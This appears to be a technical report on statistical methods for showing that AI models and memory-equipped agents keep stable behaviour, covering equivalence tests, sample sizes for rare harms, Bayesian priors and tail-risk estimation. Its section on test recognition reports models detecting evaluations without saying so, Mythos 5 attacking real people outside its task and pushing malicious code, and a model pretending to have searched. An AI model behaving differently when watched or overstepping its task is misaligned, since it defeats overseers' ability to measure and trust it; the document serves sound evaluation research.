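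They also ran null tests, comparing each original model with itself. With up to 4,000 prompts per run, the audit gave one false alarm in 24 runs for Llama and none for the other two models. An ordinary test of whether two distributions differ, repeated after every batch, gave two false alarms for Llama, none for one of the others and two for the other. These counts are too small to show that the audit did better. Tests comparing each of the ten altered versions of Llama with itself provide stronger evidence, with 2 false alarms in 240 runs.

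When the tolerance was above zero, the results depended on its size. The researchers trained Llama on five sets of unrelated tasks, such as translation and describing code, and all five versions became more toxic on average. With a tolerance of 0.0038, the distance that a change of sampling settings had caused in the original model, the audit detected a change in every version. It detected changes less often as the tolerance approached each version's own distance from the original.

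### The two errors swap places

*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) develops equivalence tests for whole distributions. Unlike standard tests for a difference, these tests start by assuming that the distributions differ by a meaningful amount.

| | Audit for change | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | Distance is at most the tolerance | Distance is at least the margin |
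| What the data can show | The model changed too much | Any change was smaller than the margin |
| Error limited to 5% | Reporting a change in a model within tolerance | Declaring a changed model stable |
| Error that depends on sample size | Missing a real change | Failing to show that a stable model is stable |
| Usual result of too little data | No alarm | No certificate |

A test's name does not always show which side bears the burden of proof. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) describes "distribution closeness testing", but closeness is the starting assumption, so a significant result shows that the datasets are *not* close.

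In the earlier example, the developer's agent gives about 840 answers per occasion, the standard error is 2 points, and both tests use a limit of 5 points. The test for a fall of more than 5 points raises an alarm only if the observed fall is at least 5 + 1.645 × 2 = 8.3 points. The equivalence test passes only if the observed change is less than 5 − 1.645 × 2 = 1.7 points in either direction. If the observed fall is between 1.7 and 8.3 points, the first test raises no alarm and the equivalence test does not pass.

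| True fall | Alarm sounds | Equivalence test passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | Almost never | 61% |
| 5 points | 5% | 5% |
| 8 points | 44% | 0.1% |

A regulator who treated a failure to detect change as proof of stability would therefore have a more than even chance of accepting an agent whose score had fallen by 8 points.

If an audit rarely detects real changes, its failure to find one is almost no evidence that the model stayed the same. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, tested eight models under changed conditions, some of which should have affected the output. At a 5% false-alarm rate, their method detected between 2% and 23% of the real effects, depending on the model. It would therefore detect no change 95% of the time when nothing had changed and 77% to 98% of the time when something had.

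One of Richter and colleagues' results shows how a generous tolerance can keep an audit from raising an alarm. They compared translations by Llama 3 70B and Aya 35B, a multilingual model, and set the tolerance at 0.0604, the distance that adding worked examples to Llama's prompt had caused. The audit raised no alarm in ten runs of up to 600 prompts, although Aya's average translation score was 55% higher (0.123 against 0.079).

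The audit can miss an excessive change even with unlimited data. Suppose an agent's aligned answers fall from 80% to 75%, and the two versions' answers are independent. With the widest bets allowed, the distance is close to 0.05. The best possible bettor typically gains about 0.36% per prompt, enough for its wealth to reach 20 after about 840 prompts if the tolerance is zero. With a tolerance of 0.01, dividing by e^ε reduces the bettor's wealth by 1% per prompt. That wealth then tends to shrink, and the alarm will probably never sound, although the distance is almost five times the tolerance. Richter and colleagues' proof that the audit eventually detects any excessive change requires the bettor's typical gain to exceed the tolerance, which is impossible here. Their experiments largely avoid this problem because they estimated distances from that typical gain.

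### An alarm in service, a certificate before release

An auditor can reasonably start from "no excessive change" when a model is already in service and has passed a thorough evaluation. The auditor then has reason to presume stability, checks often, and wants to avoid needless investigations. Richter and colleagues propose their audit as a screening tool that shows when a full evaluation is worth doing.

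Frequent checks quickly produce an unmanageable number of false alarms. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked the probabilities that models assigned to their next word, checking 189 model services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. That is roughly half a million checks, so a 5% false-alarm rate at each one would have produced about 25,000 false alarms. The study therefore flagged a change only if the test statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its running average, and found 37 suspected changes in 29 services.

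How much change should trigger an alarm depends on the alarm's purpose. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) is about detecting any change in a model's parameters. That suits a customer who wants to know whether a provider has swapped the model, but a harmless update would also count as a change.

Before release, the burden of proof should fall on the developer, who is asking others to rely on the claim that the model's values stayed stable. With an equivalence test, the developer cannot win approval by running a small study.

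A regulator can use both arrangements. The developer has to pass an equivalence test before release, an alarm runs while the model is in service, and the developer has to pass a new test after any alarm or known update. The certificate can also use data collected over time, since Koobs and Koning show how to assess equivalence as evidence accumulates.

### When 5% of agents change

Most of the equivalence tests described so far compare averages, and an average can change little even when a few agents change severely. Suppose a developer runs many copies of an agent, each with its own memory. At first, the agents give aligned answers 80% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points between agents. After a month, 5% of the agents have fallen by 60 points, to about 20%, and the rest are unchanged. The average falls by only 0.05 × 60 = 3 points.

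With a margin of 5 points and about 340 agents on each occasion, an equivalence test of the average would pass 80% of the time, even though around 17 of the agents would be giving misaligned answers four times out of five. If the affected agents' scores had fallen by 57 points and the others' had risen by 3, the average would not have changed.

Comparing whole distributions can reveal such changes, but the result depends on which distance measure is used. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any one set of scores. Wasserstein distance is the average amount scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. This table compares a collapse in a few agents' scores with a small fall in all agents' scores, assuming the original scores follow a bell curve.

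| | Every agent falls by 3 points | 5% of agents fall by 60 points |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the average | 3 points | 3 points |
| Wasserstein distance | 3 points | 3 points |
| Total variation distance | 24% | 5% |
| Agents scoring below 50% | Almost none | 5% |

Wasserstein distance is the same in both cases, and total variation distance is larger for the small general fall. Only the measure in the last row singles out the collapse. A developer who worries about a few agents going badly wrong should therefore test the share of agents below a threshold directly, and use a whole-distribution test to look for changes that nobody anticipated.

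The comparison also needs one score per agent. If the developer pools single answers, each marked aligned or not, both cases give 77% aligned and 23% misaligned, so even a perfect comparison of distributions could not distinguish them. Richter and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that their audit is not designed to find backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that appear only in response to particular inputs.

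### The price of tolerance

Comparing whole distributions can take far more data than comparing averages, especially if small differences are acceptable. For example, an agent that chooses one of 10 actions at each of four steps has 10,000 possible sequences. An identity test distinguishes equal distributions from ones that are far apart, while a tolerant test must also accept distributions that are close but not equal.

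*The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) analyses how the number of samples needed grows with the number of categories, *n*. When one distribution is known, an identity test needs a number of samples proportional to √*n*, while a tolerant test that accepts differences up to half the size of those it must reject needs one proportional to *n* / log *n*. When both distributions are unknown, as in an audit, the identity test needs about *n*^(2/3) samples.

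| Possible sequences | Identity, one known | Identity, both unknown | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (four steps) | 100 | 460 | 1,100 |
| 1,000,000 (six steps) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 72,000 |

These figures leave out constant factors, so they show how the required sample size grows, not how many samples to plan for. A tolerant test is harder than an identity test because it has to estimate the total difference rather than just detect that one exists, and that is nearly as hard as learning the probability of every sequence.

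These results hold for total variation distance. Liu and Gandy use distances based on how similar the observations are to each other. For two samples,

distance² = average similarity within sample A + average similarity within sample B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

The amount of data needed to estimate this distance does not grow with the number of categories in the same way, but a distance of 0.1, for example, is harder to interpret in terms of behaviour. In simulations with a small margin, a version of the test based on a bell-curve approximation produced too many false findings of equivalence. A version based on resampling the data controlled the error rate but had less power to detect equivalence.

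Liu and Gandy also suggest choosing the smallest margin that gives the test a desired power, so the margin again depends on the study's budget.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

Software developers run regression tests after changing a program to check that nothing has got worse. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes such tests for agents, with a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. A pass allows the new version into service if the tests cover enough of the agent's behaviour, a fail blocks it, and an inconclusive result goes to a person. Because a pass can allow a release, it ought to require evidence that the agent did not get worse.

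The simplest version compares the agent's success rate with a fixed bar. The agent passes if the whole 95% interval is at or above the bar and fails if the whole interval is below it. With a bar of 85% and an observed success rate of 90%, 50 or 100 runs are inconclusive, while 200 are just enough to pass. A pass justifies the claim that the agent is good enough, but not that it stayed stable, because an agent that fell from 99% to 90% would also pass.

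A second version compares the new agent with the old one. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point fall with 90% power takes about 100 runs per scenario. With 50 scenarios and $5 to $15 per run, one check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The figure of 100 assumes a success rate of about 95%; at 90%, the same formula gives about 190. The paper's separate formula for comparing two versions gives 150 for a fall from 95% to 85%.

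In this comparison, the agent passes if the fall in its success rate is not significant and the test had enough power. This is the power approach that drug regulators abandoned, and a pass under it is not an equivalence claim. Suppose the old version succeeds in 143 of 150 runs and the new one in 136. The fall of 4.7 percentage points is not significant (p = 0.06), so the new version passes, although the 90% interval extends to a fall of 9.5 points. The power requirement does keep the interval after a pass from extending much beyond 11 points.

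More data can turn a pass into an inconclusive verdict. With ten times as many runs and the same success rates, the fall is clearly significant but still smaller than 10 points, so it meets the conditions for neither a pass nor a fail. Yet the 90% interval, from 3.1 to 6.2 points, shows that the agent got worse by less than the 10 points the test was meant to catch.

Bhardwaj also describes a more sensitive method that compares agents' "fingerprints", such as which tools they use and how long their answers are. It reportedly had 86% power where comparing success rates had none. But every agent succeeded in every run, and the experiments with deliberately worsened agents were still in preparation. Without such positive controls, the 86% could include false alarms.

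A better rule would pass the new version only if the 90% interval excludes a 10-point fall. For an unchanged agent with a 95% success rate, this rule would reach 90% power with about 80 runs of each version, fewer than the 100 that Bhardwaj allots. With a 5-point margin, it would need about 325.

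## Rare harmful behaviour: how many trials a clean record needs

About 80 runs of each version can show that an agent's success rate has not fallen by 10 percentage points. But serious harm may occur only once in thousands of sessions, so most tests will record none. For example, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models and found no confirmed case of research sabotage (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). A clean record like this is weaker evidence of safety if an unsafe model could easily have produced the same one.

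### The likelihood ratio of a clean record

As with the clean trading runs, the chance that a model with harm rate *p* gives only harmless answers to *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Kaur divides this chance for an unsafe model by the same chance for a safe one:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

Here p_u is the harm rate of a model too dangerous to accept, and p_s is the harm rate of an acceptable model. The ratio multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged and a ratio of 0.1 divides them by ten.

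AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If an unsafe model answers 0.1% of such requests harmfully and a safe one 0.05%, the unsafe model will produce a clean record 59% of the time and the safe one 77% of the time. After a clean record, someone who thought the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe should lower the chance that it is unsafe only from 50% to 44%.

To find how many clean prompts would bring the ratio down to a target τ, set the formula equal to τ, take logarithms and solve for n:

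n = ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)] ≈ −ln τ / (p_u − p_s)

The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. A tenfold shift in the odds takes about 4,600 prompts, since −ln 0.1 is 2.303 and 2.303 / 0.0005 is about 4,600. In this table the safe model's rate is always half the unsafe one's.

| Unsafe model's harm rate | Ratio after 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts for a ratio of 0.1 | Clean prompts for a ratio of 0.01 |
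|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur sets the target by how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, a regulator should approve the model only when the odds that it is unsafe are below 1 to 100. A regulator who starts from even odds therefore needs a ratio of 0.01.

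The rule gives the strength of the evidence from a clean record, but not the chance that a safe model will produce one. When the safe rate is half the unsafe rate, the ratio and that chance are nearly equal. After 915 clean prompts the ratio is 0.01, but a safe model with a harm rate of 0.5% would get through 915 prompts without a harmful answer only about 1% of the time. A developer whose model has half the unacceptable rate should therefore plan a test that allows some harmful answers. A test of about 1,950 prompts that allows up to 12 harmful answers would have 80% power to show that the rate is below 1% if it is really 0.5%.

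A single harmful answer does not always count against a model. Suppose a test has 520 prompts, and the harmful-answer rate is 1% under the unsafe hypothesis and 0.5% under the safe one. One harmful answer then gives an unsafe-to-safe likelihood ratio of about 0.15, which favours the safe hypothesis, because an unsafe model would be expected to give about five. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05% instead, one harmful answer gives a ratio of 1.54 and counts against the model.

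### Bounding one rate and comparing two

Kaur calculated what eight public test suites could detect if a model's harm rate were 1% and an improved model's were half that. Power ranged from 15% for the smallest suite, with 250 prompts, to 59% for the largest, with 2,100. AdvBench had 23%. Reaching 80% takes about 3,679 prompts for each model:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) / 0.005²

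These figures depend only on the number of prompts and the assumed rates, so they don't rank the suites by quality. One of the eight suites measures how often models refuse harmless requests, and another consists of multiple-choice questions.

The same suites are much better suited to bounding a single model's rate. Seven of the eight have at least 299 prompts, the number a clean record needs to rule out a rate of 1%. A clean AdvBench result puts the rate below 0.57%, and 2,100 clean prompts put it below 0.14%. Comparing two models is harder because both estimates vary by chance and because the difference between the rates is smaller than the rates themselves. A suite can therefore be large enough to show that harmful answers are rarer than 1% but too small to show that they have not become more common.

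Kaur also asks what 100,000 independent trials could achieve. A clean record would halve the odds that a model is unsafe only if the unsafe rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000, or 1 in 72,000. Below that, Kaur argues, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. This limit assumes the alternative is a model half as harmful. If the alternative is a model that almost never causes harm, the limit falls to about 0.7 in 100,000.

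### Sample sizes for drift in rare behaviour

Suppose an agent takes some harmful action in 1% of sessions, and a developer wants to show that a month of memory has not raised this by 0.1 percentage points or more. With a one-sided test, 80% power and no true change, the number of independent trials in each condition is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.001² ≈ 122,000

The developer needs this many trials both with and without the memory, about 245,000 in all. Showing that the rate has moved by less than 0.1 points in either direction takes about 170,000 trials per condition. At $5 to $15 per run, the price that *AgentAssay* assumes, even the one-sided test would cost $1.2 million to $3.7 million.

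The rarer a behaviour is, the more trials it takes to rule out a given relative change in its rate. Ruling out a doubling takes roughly 1,200 trials per condition if the baseline rate is 1%, and about 1.2 million if it is 1 in 100,000.

If the developer has never seen the behaviour, bounding its rate is cheaper. For a 95% upper bound of 1 in 100,000, the margin in the earlier example of a company with 10 million sessions a month,

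n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 300,000

clean trials. A single failure raises the requirement to about 474,000. An agent with half the forbidden rate would complete 300,000 clean trials only 22% of the time.

An upper bound on the rate after a change is also an upper bound on the increase, because the increase cannot be larger than the final rate. The developer therefore needs no baseline trials to show that memory added fewer than 1 harmful act per 100,000 sessions. But the rate could have risen almost a hundredfold, from 1 in 10 million to just under 1 in 100,000, so the bound does not justify a claim that the agent's behaviour did not change.

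Correlated answers increase the number of trials needed. If a developer writes 25 prompts from each template and their answers have a correlation of 0.1, it needs about 3.4 times as many. The rate also depends on what counts as a trial. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which recorded worrying responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The 95% interval for the share of prompts that can produce harm is 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful, so readers can't work out how often a user would receive a harmful response.

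### What Bayesian methods ask of the analyst

Bayesian methods can also support a claim of stability. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates or amounts of drift, and updates it with the data to get a posterior.

One Bayesian approach uses a region of practical equivalence, which is another name for the range between the margins. Lakens (2017) describes the usual rule, which is to accept stability if the most probable 95% of the posterior lies inside that region. Because the posterior depends on a prior, the analyst has to justify the prior as well as the margins.

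The other approach uses the Bayes factor. In *Improving Inferences About Null Effects With Bayes Factors And Equivalence Tests*, Lakens, McLatchie and colleagues define it as how much the data should change one's belief in one hypothesis relative to another. Kaur's likelihood ratio is the simplest case, in which each hypothesis is a single rate. When the hypotheses cover ranges, such as "drift inside the margin" and "drift outside it", the analyst has to specify how probable each value in each range is. The analyst also needs prior odds to turn the result into a probability of stability.

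*Decisions about equivalence* (Selker, Linde and colleagues, 2021) compared these methods with the two one-sided tests. The one-sided tests and the region of practical equivalence generally needed more than 250 observations per group, even for margins of 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations. The paper recommends the Bayes factor, particularly for small studies. However, the research blog Replication Index points out that a Bayes factor can favour a false hypothesis of no effect, depending on the prior.

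With rare events, the Bayes factor can depend extremely strongly on the alternative hypothesis. In the earlier example of 520 clean prompts, the record is certain if the harm rate is exactly zero, but has a probability of 1 in 521 under a hypothesis that treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The Bayes factor in favour of zero is therefore 521 against that hypothesis, but only 1.7 against a rate of 0.1%.

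The next table shows the probability that the harm rate is below 1 in 10,000, under three priors.

| Prior | Before testing | After 520 clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely | 0.01% | 5% |
| Every tenfold range from 1 in 100 million up to 1 is equally likely | 50% | 79% |
| As if 100,000 earlier trials had all been clean | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The last analyst could have reached the same conclusion without running the test. The top row is no more neutral, because it starts by assigning almost no probability to any rate below 1 in 10,000.

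A conclusion about drift can likewise depend mainly on the prior. Suppose an agent's harm rate was 1 in 100,000 before an update, and the developer runs 10,000 clean trials afterwards. An unchanged agent would average 0.1 harmful acts in that many trials, so the clean record is little evidence about whether the rate changed. If the developer assumes that updates typically change the rate by about a quarter, the probability that the rate has less than doubled is 99.9% both before and after the trials. If the developer instead assumes that tenfold changes are typical, that probability is 62% before the trials and 78% after.

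Data from real updates can show which prior is more reasonable. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report how often OpenAI's models produced nine kinds of disallowed content in ChatGPT. Over three successive updates, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the rate more than doubled in 6 of 27 comparisons. For example, hateful content rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. These results make it hard to justify near-certainty that a rate will not double, although some of the rarer categories rest on few cases and replacing a model is not the same as giving it memories.

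Engineers who assess safety-critical software use a more cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference, which *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applies to robots. The analyst states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the method uses the most pessimistic prior that fits it. If the claim being tested is that same belief, this prior puts 90% of the probability just below 1 in 1,000 and the other 10% just above. The analyst cannot distinguish these rates from clean trials, however many there are, so confidence in the claim stays at 90%. But after 520 clean prompts, confidence that the rate is below 1% rises from 90% to 99.9%. Clean trials can therefore support a weaker claim without supporting the optimistic belief the analyst started with.

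A Bayesian analysis is most useful when the prior comes from earlier measurements of similar agents and the developer also publishes the results under a sceptical prior. The zero-event bound, which requires no prior, should appear alongside these results.

### Sharper tests

A test can reach a conclusion with fewer trials if safe and unsafe models respond to it very differently. Suppose a team of experts spends a day trying to make a model cause harm, and such attempts succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed attempt then gives a likelihood ratio of (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1), or 0.11. Kaur calculates that matching this with a fixed set of prompts would take about 4,400 clean answers if unsafe models answer harmfully 0.1% of the time and safe ones 0.05%.

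Judging such a test requires the experts' success rate against safe models as well as unsafe ones. If they also succeed against 85% of safe models, the ratio for one failed attempt is 0.67, and even five failed attempts only lower it to 0.13. To estimate both rates, the developer needs positive controls with known dangerous behaviour and models known to be acceptable. This also assumes that the real threat resembles the positive controls. Each attempt counts as one trial, however many prompts the experts send, because they choose each prompt based on earlier replies.

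Another way to sharpen a test is to sample from a less safe copy of the model and correct for the difference. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered models' internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. They then weighted each harmful answer by

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered copy

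Suppose the copy answers harmfully 20% of the time, and each harmful answer is 2,000 times less likely under the original. About 100 of 500 samples will be harmful, and each counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful answer. They add up to 0.05 harmful answers in 500 samples, so the original's estimated rate is 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) went further by training the copy to produce the rare event. The simplest events they tested were whether certain words appear in the output. For these, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling at probabilities below 1 in 10 million. With 128 samples per estimate, the estimates for such events were off by a factor of up to about 16. That is precise enough to distinguish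 1 in a billion from 1 in 100,000, but not to rule out that a probability has doubled. The largest model they tested had about 2.6 billion parameters.

Both methods require access to the model's weights, and they assume that the altered copy fails in the same ways as the original. If the original can cause harm in ways that the copy rarely does, the estimate will usually be too low, and the samples may not reveal the error. The estimate also applies only to the exact prompts tested. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the estimated rate of harmful answers from Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, from about 1 in a million to 19%.

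### Steps on the way to harm

A developer can also measure a more common event that precedes the harmful one. Suppose an agent skips a required confirmation in 2% of sessions, and 1 in 2,000 of those sessions ends in a ruinous payment, so ruinous payments occur once in 100,000 sessions. Ruling out a doubling in skipped confirmations takes about 600 trials per condition, compared with 1.2 million for the payments themselves. This substitution works only if the update has not changed the 1 in 2,000 rate. An agent that skips confirmations as often as before, but now does so on larger payments, would still pass.

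When a harm has degrees of severity, the probability of an extreme case can be estimated in steps. If 10% of prompts reach a moderate level, 10% of those reach the next, and so on, four steps give a probability of 1 in 10,000, while each step is common enough to measure. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive output, with as few as 200 evaluations. Output length provides a natural scale, but secretly copying customer data may have no intermediate stages, in which case the method can't be used. Eshra and colleagues also caution that their probabilities apply to artificially generated prompts and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

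In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer, even if the model had never given one. They then fitted a curve to the ten riskiest prompts and extended it to predict the riskiest prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. The method relies on the curve keeping its shape beyond the data and on users sending the same kinds of prompts. In a broader set of tests of the riskiest prompt, 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error for a safety claim.

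### Evidence from inside the model

Measurements of a model's internal activity can help estimate how likely a harmful output is, even when it never appears in testing. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) introduced a method that splits the activity behind each answer into a part that pushes towards a particular rare word and a remainder. Pairing the first part from each answer with the remainder from every answer turns 1,000 observed answers into a million hypothetical ones, some of which may produce that word.

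The method assumes that the two parts vary independently. The calculation removes any correlation between them, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If the remainder tends to suppress the word when the push towards it is strongest, the estimate will be too high, and the opposite pattern will make it too low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes this source of bias and studies such estimates for probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. These results are for a single next word, but an agent's harmful act may take dozens of steps, so for now internal evidence is more useful for choosing where to test than for certifying a rate.

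### When a model recognises the test

Every calculation so far assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Suppose instead that it recognises a share *s* of the trials as tests and never causes harm in those. Then

harm rate in testing = (1 − *s*) × harm rate in use

If the model recognises 99% of the trials as tests, 300,000 clean trials count as only 3,000, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises all of them, no number of clean trials gives a useful upper bound.

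Comparing scores before and after an update does not solve the problem, because the update can also change how often the agent recognises tests. Suppose an agent's harm rate in use doubles from 1% to 2%, while the share of tests it recognises rises from 50% to 75%. If it causes no harm in the tests it recognises, the measured rate is 0.5% both times, and a large enough equivalence test will wrongly indicate stability. Positive controls can mislead in the same way, since, as Kaur notes, a test that catches an unsafe control may miss unsafe behaviour in a target that recognises the evaluation.

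XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested.

Asking a model whether it noticed a test is an unreliable way to find out. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Internal measurements can reveal more. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave little or no estimate of how the model would otherwise have behaved.

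A model does not always behave more safely when it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a model's awareness of a test shifted its behaviour by different amounts and in different directions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside its task. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. A developer should therefore not dismiss harmful acts in a test just because the model thought its targets were simulated.

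The most direct remedy is to make tests resemble ordinary use. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2, asked to classify transcripts, labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for the simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

Real conversations also provide many trials. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues planned to detect any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in at least 1 in 35,000 (0.00286%) of about 700,000 conversations after release. At that rate, a behaviour would appear 20 times on average. They assumed their audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. They found none.

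Before GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues used simulated conversations to predict how often it would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated software and the real system, so more simulated conversations would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong rate.

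## Planning a study of agents with memory: how many agents, for how long

Showing that an average score has barely changed takes far fewer trials than showing that a rare harm stays rare. But when a study tests whether memory changes an agent's values, each trial takes weeks, because the agent has to accumulate memory before anyone can measure its effect.

Suppose a developer wants to claim that after eight weeks of work with memory, agents' rate of aligned answers differs by less than 5 percentage points from that of matched agents without accumulated memory. That claim determines most of the study's design.

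### From the claim to the protocol

- The independent unit is one agent with its own history. The average of its answers to 100 probe questions counts as one observation.
- Both groups use the same model and instructions, and the developer assigns jobs to the groups at random.
- The margin is 5 points in either direction. In a real study, the developer would first tie this figure to a consequential action.
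- Each of the two one-sided tests has a 5% error rate, and the study should have 80% power if memory has no effect.
- The developer subtracts one group's average from the other's and claims stability only if the whole 90% interval lies between −5 and +5.

The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) sets a stricter error rate of 2.5% on each side. Meeting it would take about a fifth more agents.

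The right matched control depends on the claim. If the claim is about what agents remember, the controls should carry neutral notes of the same length, because any extra text can change an agent's choices. If the claim is about switching memory on at all, the controls should have no notes.

Asking the questions can also change the agent, which may store them in its memory and recognise them later. The developer can avoid this by saving each agent's memory at the end of week eight, loading it into a new copy for every question and deleting the copy afterwards. Both groups should answer at the same time and on the same servers. Kaplan's unmodified model shifted by about 3 points between servers, which is more than half of the margin here.

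### Variation between agents and within them

Two agents with the same instructions can score differently because their memories took different courses, or because each answer is partly a matter of chance. Asking an agent more questions reduces only the second kind of variation. With *m* agents in a group and *k* probes per agent,

variance of the group's average = between-agent variance / *m* + within-agent variance / (*m* × *k*)

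The example uses assumed standard deviations of 8 points for agents' true scores and 30 points for single answers around an agent's own score. A pilot study would have to replace both figures. The 30-point figure is below the 40 points that an 80% aligned rate would normally give, because all agents answer the same questions, so differences between easy and hard questions cancel out.

With 100 probes, each agent's score has a variance of 8² + 30²/100 = 64 + 9 = 73. Putting this into the usual sample-size formula for equivalence gives

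agents per group = 2 × 73 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / margin²

A margin of 5 points therefore takes 51 agents per group, 2 points takes 313, and 1 point takes 1,251. More probes help only up to a point:

| Probes per agent | Agents per group for a 5-point margin |
|---|---|
| 10 | 106 |
| 25 | 69 |
| 100 | 51 |
| 400 | 46 |
| Unlimited | 44 |

A developer who treated every answer as independent would calculate that 661 answers per group were enough and run only seven agents in each. The real standard error would then be about 4.6 points, nearly three times the calculated one. If memory had shifted the score by 5 points, the developer would have about a 22% chance of wrongly concluding that the score was stable, instead of 5%.

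These figures apply only to the 100 questions in the study. To generalize to similar questions, the developer must allow for memory affecting some questions more than others. If its effect varied between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, the estimate would have an extra standard error of 1 point, however many agents took part. The 5-point margin would then require 77 agents per group. With 214 questions or fewer, no number of agents would be enough for a 2-point margin.

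### What a pilot, pairing and a one-sided claim change

The assumed spread of 8 points matters more than any other number in the plan. If the true spread were 4 points, 18 agents per group would be enough for the 5-point margin. If it were 16, the study would need 182.

A small pilot can estimate the variance, but only roughly. With ten agents per group, there is a one in five chance that the true variance is at least 1.4 times the pilot's estimate. A careful developer whose pilot gave the variance assumed here would plan for about 70 agents per group instead of 51. After a pilot with 30 agents per group, 60 would be enough.

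The developer should not also use the observed spread to set the margin. *Equivalence testing for linear regression* (2020) points out that the usual test is incorrect when researchers define the margin as a multiple of the standard deviation in their own data. The margin then varies by chance, and the test does not account for that variation.

Pairing can reduce the number of agents needed. The developer gives each agent with memory a partner that has the same job, users and instructions but no accumulated memory, and analyses the difference within each pair. If the shared features account for half of the between-agent variance, 29 pairs are enough for the 5-point margin. If the variance comes entirely from agents writing different notes, pairing does not reduce the number needed.

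A one-sided test to show that aligned answers have not fallen by 5 points or more takes 37 agents per group, but passing it would not justify calling the agents' values "stable". Allowing for a small real effect is often more important, and it increases the number of agents needed. If memory lowers the score by 2.5 points, the two-sided test needs 145 agents per group for an 80% chance of passing.

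### Leaks and missing agents

Some control agents may accidentally keep their memory, for example if a log file survives between sessions. Medical trials have the same problem when patients switch treatments. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch, the chance of a false claim of non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. If a tenth of the controls in the 51-agent study kept their memory, the risk of a false claim of stability would rise from 5% to about 9% when the true drift was exactly 5 points.

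The reverse can also happen when agents in the memory group rarely open their files. The developer should record how often these agents open them and include a few agents with deliberately harmful notes as a positive control.

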